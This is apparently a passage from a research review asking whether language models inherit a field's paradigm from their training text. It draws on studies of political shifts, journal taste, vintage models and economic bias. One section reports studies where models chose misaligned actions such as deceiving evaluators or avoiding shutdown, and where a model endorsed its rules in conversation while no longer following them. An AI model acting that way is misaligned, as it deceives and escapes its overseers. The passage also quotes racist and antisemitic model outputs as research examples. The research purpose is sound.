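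Training on right-leaning economics text lowered the average score on other subjects by 0.186, and training on left-leaning economics text raised it by 0.168. The shifts extended to criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Answers to questions without political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. A multiple-choice version of the test, which needed no judge, showed the same pattern. The effect was much smaller in Google's Gemma-3, at −0.04 and +0.09. In GPT-4.1, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data removed most of the rightward shift but only about half of the leftward one.

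When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in a prompt instead of training GPT-4.1 on them, the model moved almost as far on economics but less on other subjects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports shifts of about 14 to 23 points in smaller models on items at levels that the training did not cover, which appears to be a similar spread beyond the training material.

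These results are good evidence that beliefs can shift together, but beliefs that do so may not form a paradigm. Graham and colleagues got similar political shifts from 100 answers about music. One version of the answers favoured country, and the other favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. Liking country music implies nothing about environmental law, and the two are connected only because some of the same people hold both views. Models trained on right-leaning economics even became more likely to choose right over left, and clockwise over anticlockwise, in questions about physical directions.

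Graham and colleagues suggest that the model partly infers what kind of person would have written the training answers, and then answers other questions as that person would. In Kuhn's example of the moving Earth, by contrast, the ideas changed together because of what they meant. Either mechanism could make a model's answers to several questions shift together, so a test for joint assumptions needs more evidence than a correlation.

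### Learning which questions a field values

A paradigm also settles which questions are worth asking. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether a model can learn this from a field's published articles. They reduced articles from eight social sciences to short pitches that gave only the research question and its theoretical framing. With help from experts in each field, they sorted the journals into four tiers of prestige. They then fine-tuned models on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches per field, each labeled only with its journal's tier, and asked the models to name the tiers of newer articles.

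Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Scores for the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management the best score was 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, deciding by majority vote, scored 41.6% on the pitches where the vote wasn't tied. Eleven leading general-purpose models, tested in March 2026 with instructions based on experts' criteria, averaged 31.1%.

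Ordinary pretraining seems to pass on some of a field's standards, even though the general-purpose models could barely tell the tiers apart after probably learning from a great many articles in these journals. Gong and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which the model compared two management pitches directly. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 76.0% of the time before any special training and 84.3% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. So the original model could already rank ideas fairly well, and part of its difficulty lay in assigning grades. Six of the 11 general-purpose models never gave the lowest grade. Gong and colleagues attribute this leniency to post-training on human preferences.

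Much of what the models gained from fine-tuning was specific to the field they were trained on. GPT-4.1 trained on management pitches averaged only 37.9% in the other seven fields, and the smaller models did worse. If the models had learned only a general preference for frequent ideas, a possibility raised by Scholten and colleagues' account, more of their skill should have transferred to other fields.

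The standards also depended on the date of the text. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles called about 50% too many ideas exceptional. Gong and colleagues think this is because top journals have since become harder to get into.

The way the models learned resembles Kuhn's account of exemplars. Written criteria helped the general-purpose models little, while thousands of examples with no explanation helped a lot. When Gong and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning step by step to the correct tier, it reached only 40.3%. That was one training setup in one field, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless for such judgements.

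The models may have learned something shallower than taste, such as which topics and phrases go with which journals. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would then have done better than chance, but a model might need the labelled examples to learn which topics go with which tier. When the team cut the management pitches down to short statements, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model seems to have relied heavily on how the full pitches were written.

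Gong and colleagues warn that models trained this way may favour dominant paradigms, but they did not compare equally good pitches from rival schools. Their result shows that a model can inherit a field's ranking of questions, which is one component of a framework. To show that a model inherits the framework itself, they would need to find that the same training also changed how the model explains events or weighs evidence.

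### Does pretraining or later training matter more?

The Qwen, politics and journal experiments all changed the text late in training, but models are trained on most of a field's literature earlier, during pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the two stages without pretraining new models. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions with example answers. They fine-tuned each model on each collection three times and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, scoring each bias between −1 and 1. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage it would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether the figure would be more than 74%.

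Every fine-tuned model then had a list of 32 scores, which made it possible to ask what the most similar lists had in common. One standard measure is the silhouette score,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and *b* is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Pretraining mattered more, as the title of the paper says, but 0.104 is still a weak separation. Itzhak and colleagues found the same order among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

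Belief bias is the effect of prior beliefs on judging whether an argument is valid. On one measure of it, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on their usual collections, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the collections, most versions of each model still leaned in the same direction as before the swap, so something from pretraining had set the direction of a bias that appeared only after fine-tuning.

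The differences between OLMo and T5 may not come from their training text. The models also differ in size and internal design, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the text. It also measures 32 tendencies individually, so it does not test for a framework. Two models can have similar tendencies without any of those tendencies depending on another.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compares the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B with the assistant Meta made from it, using a psychological survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Post-training had clearly changed the answers. The assistant rated the world as significantly less good, safe and alive than the pretrained model did, while their scores for "enticing" did not differ.

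The two findings are compatible, because Itzhak and colleagues compared one kind of fine-tuning with another, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared post-training with none. Post-training could push all assistants in roughly the same direction while pretraining still accounts for many of the differences between them. The survey result comes from a single pair of models. It is also weaker evidence of a connected outlook than it looks, because the "good" score reuses most of the questions from the other scales and would tend to fall when they do.

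### Changing the text from the beginning

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems chose harmful actions for one model and responsible actions for the other.

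In the test, each model chose between two actions in an imagined situation. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want, such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time. The model trained on extra negative documents chose it 51% of the time, and the model trained on extra positive documents chose it 9% of the time.

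The artificial documents described situations like those in the test, with an average of more than 2,700 of each kind per question. To check for copying, Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 questions from textbooks and wrote no documents for them. On these questions, the positive documents still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, filtering reduced them to 22%, and the negative documents made no difference.

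This is the most direct evidence in this section that pretraining text shapes a default. The filtering result is especially relevant because it concerns text that people had written for their own reasons. But the default is limited to what an AI assistant will probably do when tempted. It covers deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, so it is broader than a stereotype about nurses. Tice and colleagues did not test whether it came with its own standards of evidence or way of explaining things, so it is best described as a single broad tendency. Each model was also trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

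The effect partly survived later training. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and instructed them to be helpful and harmless, the model trained with positive documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained with negative documents now also did better than the ordinary one, when it should have done worse if models simply kept the proportions of their pretraining text.

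OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a follow-up on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers added the documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. The positive and negative documents still had opposite effects on the original multiple-choice questions, but the effects were smaller. In realistic conversations and tasks where the model acted on its own, the researchers found no consistent difference between the two. They called the results preliminary, and they used one fixed set of documents and no safety training. The results still suggest that what a model learns from text may show mainly in its answers to questions that resemble that text.

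Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much later training it takes to reverse such an effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, this model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a test that only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

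In another experiment, Baines and colleagues came close to testing whether a model that learns some of a set of rules also picks up the rest. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five fully and followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The parts of an invented charter need not depend on one another as the parts of a scientific theory do, so these results are not strong evidence against inherited paradigms. As with Gong's models, examples mattered more than descriptions. Both models followed the two remaining rules less often when the midtraining documents only described those rules than when they showed them in use.

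## What do models trained only on old text show?

De Bernardis could not tell whether old books had given Qwen a new framework or had only made it use one it already had. A vintage model avoids this problem because its developers train it from scratch on text published before a chosen date. If the text stops in 1930, the model cannot pick up an assumption that nobody wrote down until 1950. Testers also know where all the model's training text came from, so they can compare its assumptions with those in the books and journals of the period and with those of a model trained on today's web.

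Training models only on old text comes close to a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control create two groups that differ in one important respect. Here history changed the assumptions in the text, and researchers only have to train one model on text from before the change and another on text from after it. Prompting a modern model to disregard modern knowledge is a poor substitute. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove such a model's hindsight, and compare it to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

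### Three vintage models

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents the model best suited to the comparison. Talkie, released that month, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is based on United States copyright, which has expired for works published before 1931. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

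Talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that were anachronistic for 1930, the gap on the knowledge tests roughly halved. They suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. A raw difference in scores between an old model and a new one is therefore weak evidence of a different worldview. Testers looking for paradigms can drop questions about television, which reveal little about a model trained on text up to 1930, but they need to keep questions that scientists of 1930 understood and answered differently from scientists today.

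TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff, 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained its 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 onwards, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries. To check the cutoff, they collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how much each description surprised the model, in bits per byte:

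BPB = *L* / (*B* ln 2).

Here *L* is the model's total prediction error on the description, and *B* is the description's length in bytes. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie's average rose from 1.14 before its cutoff to 1.61 after it. The results for Llama 3.1, a modern model, varied fairly little across the centuries.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to date and explain 1,744 of the events. A post-trained version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of the events before 1913, and the chat version of talkie did so for 34.5% of those before its cutoff. For later events, no model exceeded 0.1%. For TypewriterLM, this is weak evidence that the training data contained no modern text, because a model that recalls so few of the events covered in its training data would recall few later ones even if some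 modern text had slipped in.

The third project, Ranke-4B from the University of Zurich, is a family of models. According to the developer news site daily.dev, each has 4 billion parameters, the training data totals 80 billion tokens, and the cutoffs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Comparing the models could show when an assumption changed. For example, if the 1929 and 1933 models explained unemployment differently, the cause would probably be the text from the years between.

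### Where the period's assumptions differ from ours

The clearest measurements concern moral questions. For *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wrote 12 unfinished sentences based on old survey questions, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and paid work for married women. Talkie and OpenAI's gpt-5.5 each completed every sentence 25 times with a one-word verdict and a reason. The two models' most common verdicts were opposite on 10 of the 12 sentences.

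In one completion, talkie called marriage between people of different races unsuccessful "because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This expresses a prejudice and also an assumption about causes, that racial difference itself makes marriages unhappy. However, Yakura and colleagues picked this completion from many as a clear example for people to guess, and did not test whether the same assumption affected talkie's answers on other subjects.

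The figure of 10 out of 12 also overstates how far the models differ in general. Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, including some from survey questions on which opinion had shifted a great deal. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so they restricted it to two options. The modern model had also been through extensive post-training, which may explain some of its verdicts better than the date of its training text does.

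Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie with the public on the eight sentences for which they had Gallup poll results. Talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Coin flips would match at least five about 36% of the time. The polls also date from 1936 or later, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed since talkie's cutoff. These figures are good evidence that talkie's moral defaults differ from a modern assistant's, but very weak evidence that they match those of the American public in 1930.

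Most other reports are anecdotes. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking talkie about the distant future and getting an answer about Heaven and "the end of all things terrestrial". Breen takes this as a sign that the model works within the epistemology of its period, since people then usually thought about the far future in religious terms. The question did not mention religion, so the answer suggests a default framework, but it is only one answer.

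Breen's other probes suggest that talkie mixes the assumptions of several generations rather than reflecting only those of 1930, and that the wording of a prompt can pull it towards one generation. When Breen asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. One answer named Buchanan as the current president and Lincoln as his likely successor. In response to questions about themselves, most copies described men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician or journalist.

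TypewriterLM shows a similar mixture in its vocabulary. Luo and colleagues asked it to define nine words whose meanings changed during industrialisation. It defined "train", "wheel", "traffic" and "gear" in terms of railways or transport, but described a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses and "matches" as the act of matching. The researchers call this test preliminary because a different prompt could bring out another sense.

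*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained models on Polish text from before 1918, reports that two of its models continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with antisemitic newspaper prose. The smaller model produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and invented the statistics. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice with no ethnic subject. The first prompt named the topic and, by calling it a "question", already contained part of the period's assumption. The result therefore shows that the models can reproduce the period's framework, but not whether they do so by default.

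The only report on astronomy comes from a hobbyist. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes a model with only 17.7 million parameters, whose training text stops in 1543, the year Copernicus published. Its maker writes that its output describes an Earth-centred cosmos and a medicine based on bodily humours. But the model can't sustain an argument for a paragraph, and neither could De Bernardis's small model. Göttlich and colleagues, who built Ranke-4B, say that models trained only on old text reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than prompted models do, but their article gives no figures.

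### Having a period's assumptions and imitating them

A modern chatbot can also produce Victorian opinions on request, so a test needs to distinguish a model that has a period's habits from one that imitates them. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on this difference. Its 866 questions come from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question gives a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and the correct answers are nearly always quoted word for word from a text of the time.

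One question shows why specifying a date is not enough. It asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have seen it in 1922. The historian's real answer credits Indians with starting Western education there before Macaulay wrote about it. One of the wrong answers, from a colonial government report of 1882, gives Macaulay the decisive role. Both views belong to the period, and a model that simply adopted the most common one would fail the question.

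Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. For likelihood scoring, they calculated the probability a model assigned to the real answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones, and counted the most probable as the model's answer. For free writing, the model wrote its own answer, and a Claude model compared it with real answers from the period and, on harder questions, with wrong ones too. The table gives scores out of 100, which can be compared only within the same method.

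| Method and model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: talkie, before post-training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood: talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Likelihood: Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Likelihood: Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Free writing: talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
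| Free writing: GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Free writing: GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie led every category of likelihood scoring. In free writing it was far behind the newest commercial models, although its chat version beat the older GPT-4o at writing for a given context. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. Likelihood scoring measures how much probability a model assigns to different continuations, which is close to what this report calls the model's default. Free writing requires only one suitable answer, which a model may reach after long reasoning about what a Victorian would have written. GPT-6 Astra's high score therefore shows that it can produce period answers. Talkie's low score may mainly reflect that a 13-billion-parameter model is bad at following complicated instructions.

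The commercial models' mistakes also look like imitation. Underwood and colleagues found that these models exaggerate whatever differs most from modern manners, using too many "thees" and "thous" and making female characters implausibly pious. The models also depend on being told whom to imitate. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when it received the right questions with the wrong contexts. All the reasoning models tested could usually spot the problem afterwards, preferring the real answer to their own failed one in 71% to 84% of cases.

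Talkie's lead in likelihood scoring is limited evidence of period assumptions, because many of the answers are long enough for prose style to decide the result. Fine-tuning Qwen on period text raised its score for missing text from 8.6 to 36.2, almost to talkie's level, while its score for knowledge and inference fell slightly. It apparently learned the period's prose style without gaining more of its knowledge. Talkie's ten-point lead over its twin on knowledge and inference is harder to attribute to style, though those answers also use the wording of old reference books.

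However, style and assumptions cannot always be separated. Underwood and colleagues quote a medical textbook of 1888: "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model wrote that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. Only the old sentence implies a single cause. A model that favors the old wording may also favor single-cause explanations, but a tester would have to check for that preference in other answers, preferably by comparing single-cause and multi-cause explanations written in the same style.

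### How later ideas get in

All these comparisons assume that the old text contains nothing modern, which is hard to ensure. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can still give some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but misdated modern documents can get past such a filter, as can old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

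Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues that date a series by its first year. A series on American mineral resources began in 1882, so the filter accepted a later volume that describes the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, and one of its modern volumes is probably why an early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

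Old Chinese books are harder still, because the open collections give no publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a first attempt at a model with an 1840 cutoff, for which software dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The software mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection contained some scattered modern material but little else written after 1644. Liu then redated the books and trained a new model, but a later check still found at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840.

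The Ranke-4B team dates documents more cautiously. Team member DGoettlich explained in an online discussion that they drop documents when the source is unsure of the date and otherwise use the latest possible date (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). The team also checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and none from after it.

Checks of this kind can detect leaked facts but miss leaked assumptions, which are what the paradigm hypothesis is about. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 could have leaked into their model without showing up in tests about events. For example, a modern editor's introduction to an old novel might contain no datable facts but still treat the characters' views on women as a prejudice that needs explaining. If a vintage model trained on that introduction questioned those views, it would appear to have moved beyond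 the assumptions of its period. Leakage is also a possible explanation whenever a vintage model seems to rediscover later science, as GPT-1900 did with parts of modern physics.

Scanning errors, by contrast, make a vintage model less capable, and a tester could easily mistake its confused answers for an unfamiliar way of thinking. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would worsen contamination from later knowledge.

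Post-training brings in modern judgement more directly. Levine and colleagues first used examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to converse. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. After this process, one earlier version answered in numbered lists like those in web articles. Breen suspects that the etiquette manuals also pulled the chat version back towards the late Victorian period, even though the underlying model contains detailed knowledge of the 1920s.

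Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's post-training by limiting each example answer to the words of a particular old passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the first thousand questions, and modern models filtered the examples for quality, so modern standards for a good answer could still have influenced the result.

### Could talkie and its twin settle the question?

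Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for drawing valid conclusions from a vintage model. They wrote them for a study in which 240 people talked with either talkie or gpt-5.5. Those who talked with talkie became less inclined to think that people were morally better a century ago. That result measures the participants rather than the model, but the requirements also apply to a direct comparison of talkie with its twin.

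Suppose a tester asks both models why similar fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists in 1930 rejected the idea that continents move, and many explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Geologists today explain the fossils by the movement of the continents.

*Historical grounding* requires the tester to state what text the model was trained on and whom the model is supposed to represent. Published authors were more educated and better connected than most people, so talkie cannot represent everyone alive in 1930. This matters less for a scientific paradigm, which is held by a small group of people who did publish. A bigger difficulty is that talkie's text spans a long period. It includes geology from before anyone had proposed that continents drift and from the later dispute over the idea, and its physics includes both the ether and Einstein's relativity.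 The tester would need to check talkie's answers against geology textbooks from particular decades.

*Temporal integrity* requires the cutoff to hold for the whole system that people use, including its post-training. The tester could avoid Claude's influence by using the versions of both models from before post-training. Yakura and colleagues are unclear about whether their historical model was instruction-tuned, since they write in one appendix that it was not and in another that it was. The tester should also look for leaks on the subject being tested, because Talkie's knowledge of the United Nations is little evidence of whether its training data included geology from the 1960s.

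*Interaction specification* means fixing the prompts in advance and reporting the alternatives. Wording can change the meaning of a question for an old model. When Yakura and colleagues wrote a sentence about a woman ending a pregnancy, talkie interpreted it as childbirth, so they had to add the word "deliberately". Prose style can also affect scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the language of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, talkie's barely changed, and that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The question about fossils should therefore appear in both old and modern prose, without terms that reveal either theory.

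*Comparative attribution* is the question of what else differs between the models besides the date of their text. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style and ability, and name talkie's twin as a closer comparison. Using the twin removes the differences in architecture and computation, but the training texts still differ in scanning errors and prose style. They also differ in their mix of subjects, since patents and court decisions have no close equivalent in most web text. If talkie explained the fossils by land bridges and its twin explained them by moving continents, the date of the text would be the most likely reason, but if talkie only gave vaguer answers, bad scans would explain the difference just as well.

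Comparing models with different cutoff dates can separate the effect of the date from other differences between models. Liu trained three small models with the same design and text preparation but different cutoffs. The surprise of one with an 1840 cutoff was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events before 1821, with both measured relative to a modern model. Adding later court records to the training text lowered the ratio to 1.16, and the two models began to diverge at the 1820s, where the added records start. Liu measured knowledge of events, but testers could ask the five Ranke-4B models about a theory that scientists abandoned between 1913 and 1946 and check whether its standards of evidence disappeared from the answers along with its conclusions.

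## Do current models favour one school where the answer can be checked?

Comparing an old model with a new one can show that their assumptions differ, but not which assumptions are mistaken. To find out whether a current model favours one school, a tester can ask it questions where the schools disagree and the answer has been published, then check whether its wrong answers tend to agree with one school.

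### Rival predictions in economics

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 10,490 cause-and-effect findings in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a treatment, an outcome and a sign, which records whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. For example, the treatment might be a rise in the minimum wage and the outcome employment. Pro-market economists expect employment to fall because labour costs more, while pro-intervention economists expect it to hold up because better-paid workers spend more or because workers and jobs are better matched.

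Lee and colleagues asked four language models which sign each side would expect for every finding, in order to pick out the contested items. The models saw the original paper's title and a description of the setting, but not the result. A majority vote gave the two sides different signs on 1,056 findings. The published result matched one side's prediction on 878 of these, the intervention side's on 507 and the market side's on 371.

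The researchers then gave 20 models the setting, the treatment and the outcome, and asked for the sign. Their main measure, the accuracy gap, is *I* − *M*, where *I* is the percentage of the 507 intervention-side items that a model got right and *M* is the percentage of the 371 market-side items. They also calculated a directional error score,

*B* = 100 × (*a* − *b*) / *n*,

where *a* is the number of wrong answers that matched the intervention side's prediction, *b* is the number that matched the market side's, and *n* is the number of all wrong answers. If a model made 100 mistakes, 45 towards intervention, 35 towards the market and 20 towards neither, its score would be +10.

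The table shows four individual models, along with averages for closed models (which outsiders can use only through the developer's service) and open models (whose parameters anyone can download). The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | *I* | *M* | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models (13) | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Open models (7) | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |
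| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the published result favoured intervention. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose gap was −0.9. All 20 models also did worse on contested items than on the rest. Closed models averaged 60.8% on the full set of 1,056 contested items and 74.5% on the others.

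The gap changed little across five rewordings of the question, staying between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones. To test whether market-side items were harder, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, then paired 352 items from each side by subject and difficulty. After this matching, the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 points to 9.5. The check is not fully independent, because GPT-5-mini was also one of the models tested.

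The gap was 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade. A general preference for government action should have produced more similar gaps across subjects, although the trade figure comes from just 38 items.

### Would an impartial model show the same gap?

The published results support the intervention side on 57.7% of the 878 items. When the models' answers matched one side's prediction, they matched the intervention side's at a similar rate, 59.5%. A model could therefore produce much of the gap just by learning how often published results support each side.

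Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers on each side. For the rest it guesses, choosing the intervention side's sign with probability *g*. Its accuracy on the two kinds of item is then

*I* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g* and *M* = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*).

If a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest at the journals' own rate of 57.7%, *I* is 70.4% and *M* is 59.6%. The 20 models averaged 70.3% and 59.8%. The 30% was chosen only to match their overall accuracy, but given that accuracy, the journals' lean accounts for the whole average gap between *I* and *M*.

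This imaginary model has no economic opinions. If it leaned further and chose the intervention side every time it was unsure, its accuracy on the 878 items would rise from 66% to 70%, and the gap would widen to 70 points. A large gap can therefore come from sensible forecasting.

The directional error score is a better guide to whether a model leans further than the journals do. A model that guesses every answer at the journals' rate makes about 150 mistakes in each direction, because it gets a larger share of the market-side items wrong but there are fewer of them. Its score is close to zero, and remains so if it knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. The closed models' average of +2.3 is therefore a very small extra lean towards intervention, and the open models' +7.3 is a modest one.

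The journals' lean explains the models' average much better than the differences between them. Solving the two equations for each model suggests that, when unsure, GPT-5.2 chose the intervention side about 58% of the time, almost exactly the journals' rate, while Qwen 3-8B chose it about 65% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 47%. These estimates are rough because they assume that every answer matched one side or the other.

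Post-training may account for some of these differences. Lee and colleagues tested two Qwen models before and after post-training. The models' directional error scores were −2.0 and +1.9 before, close to the zero expected of a model that has only learned the journals' proportions, and +9.6 and +16.9 after. This fits the earlier account of training, in which prediction reproduces the proportions of the text and post-training can then exaggerate a majority. But both models come from one developer, and the Claude results suggest that post-training elsewhere may have had the opposite effect. More recent releases in the test also tended to do relatively better on market-side items than earlier ones. Developers have since released newer models, so the average gap may no longer describe the models people use.

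Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of published results may contribute to the gap, and they controlled for one way this could happen. If models answer "positive" too often, and intervention-side results are more often positive, a gap will appear even if the models favour neither school. Controlling for the sign of the result reduced the intervention side's advantage by only about a tenth, but it doesn't remove the effect of models learning which side is usually right.

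Matching the items by difficulty doesn't solve this either, because a model still applies the journals' proportions to a test with equal numbers of items from each side. On the matched items, the imaginary model would have a directional error score of about +15, even though it has no preference of its own. That may be why the number of real models with a positive score rose from 15 to 18 after matching.

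To use the journals' proportions, a model has to recognise, at least implicitly, which answer favours intervention. This means it has learned something about the schools, but it does not necessarily explain events as either school would. Lee and colleagues asked each model for a short explanation along with the sign, but scored only the sign. The explanations might reveal more. A model that used pro-intervention mechanisms even when it predicted a pro-market result would have the pro-intervention school's frame without its stance.

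The researchers also added one related finding to the prompt, chosen because it supported one side. This did not reliably move answers towards that side. With a market-side example, market-side answers were even 4.6 points less common on market-side items, although the comparison used somewhat different items. A single finding is a weak cue to a school's way of thinking, so this test gives little evidence about whether the models could adopt one.

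### What the answer key cannot reveal

The correct answers in this test come from journals, which select what they publish. Lee and colleagues chose leading journals for their strict review, but they point out that a collection of sound studies can still be skewed. For example, if economists mostly studied price controls in markets where they suspected a monopoly, the published results would support intervention more often than results from a random sample of markets would. A model trained on those results would share the skew, and the test would mark its answers correct.

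The test can detect only disagreement with the journals, and a model that shares the journals' assumptions gets a higher score. This matters more for the paradigm hypothesis than for a test of political lean, because the hypothesis predicts that models share their field's assumptions.

Both sides also accept a statistically significant estimate from a particular setting as the answer to the question. An economist who rejected that standard of evidence could not express the objection by choosing a sign. The test therefore compares two views of policy within one way of doing economics, whereas a paradigm in Kuhn's sense would include the standard of evidence.

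The labels may also be biased, because the four models that decided what each side would expect came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, all of which were also under test. If these models tend to credit the intervention side with whichever prediction they find more plausible, intervention-side items would be the ones where the plausible answer is correct, and similar models would do better on them. Two economics professors checked 126 of the labels; one accepted 93.6% and the other 98.35%. This is reassuring, but they could already see the labels, and it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to arrive at the same one independently.

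### An assumption that medicine withdrew

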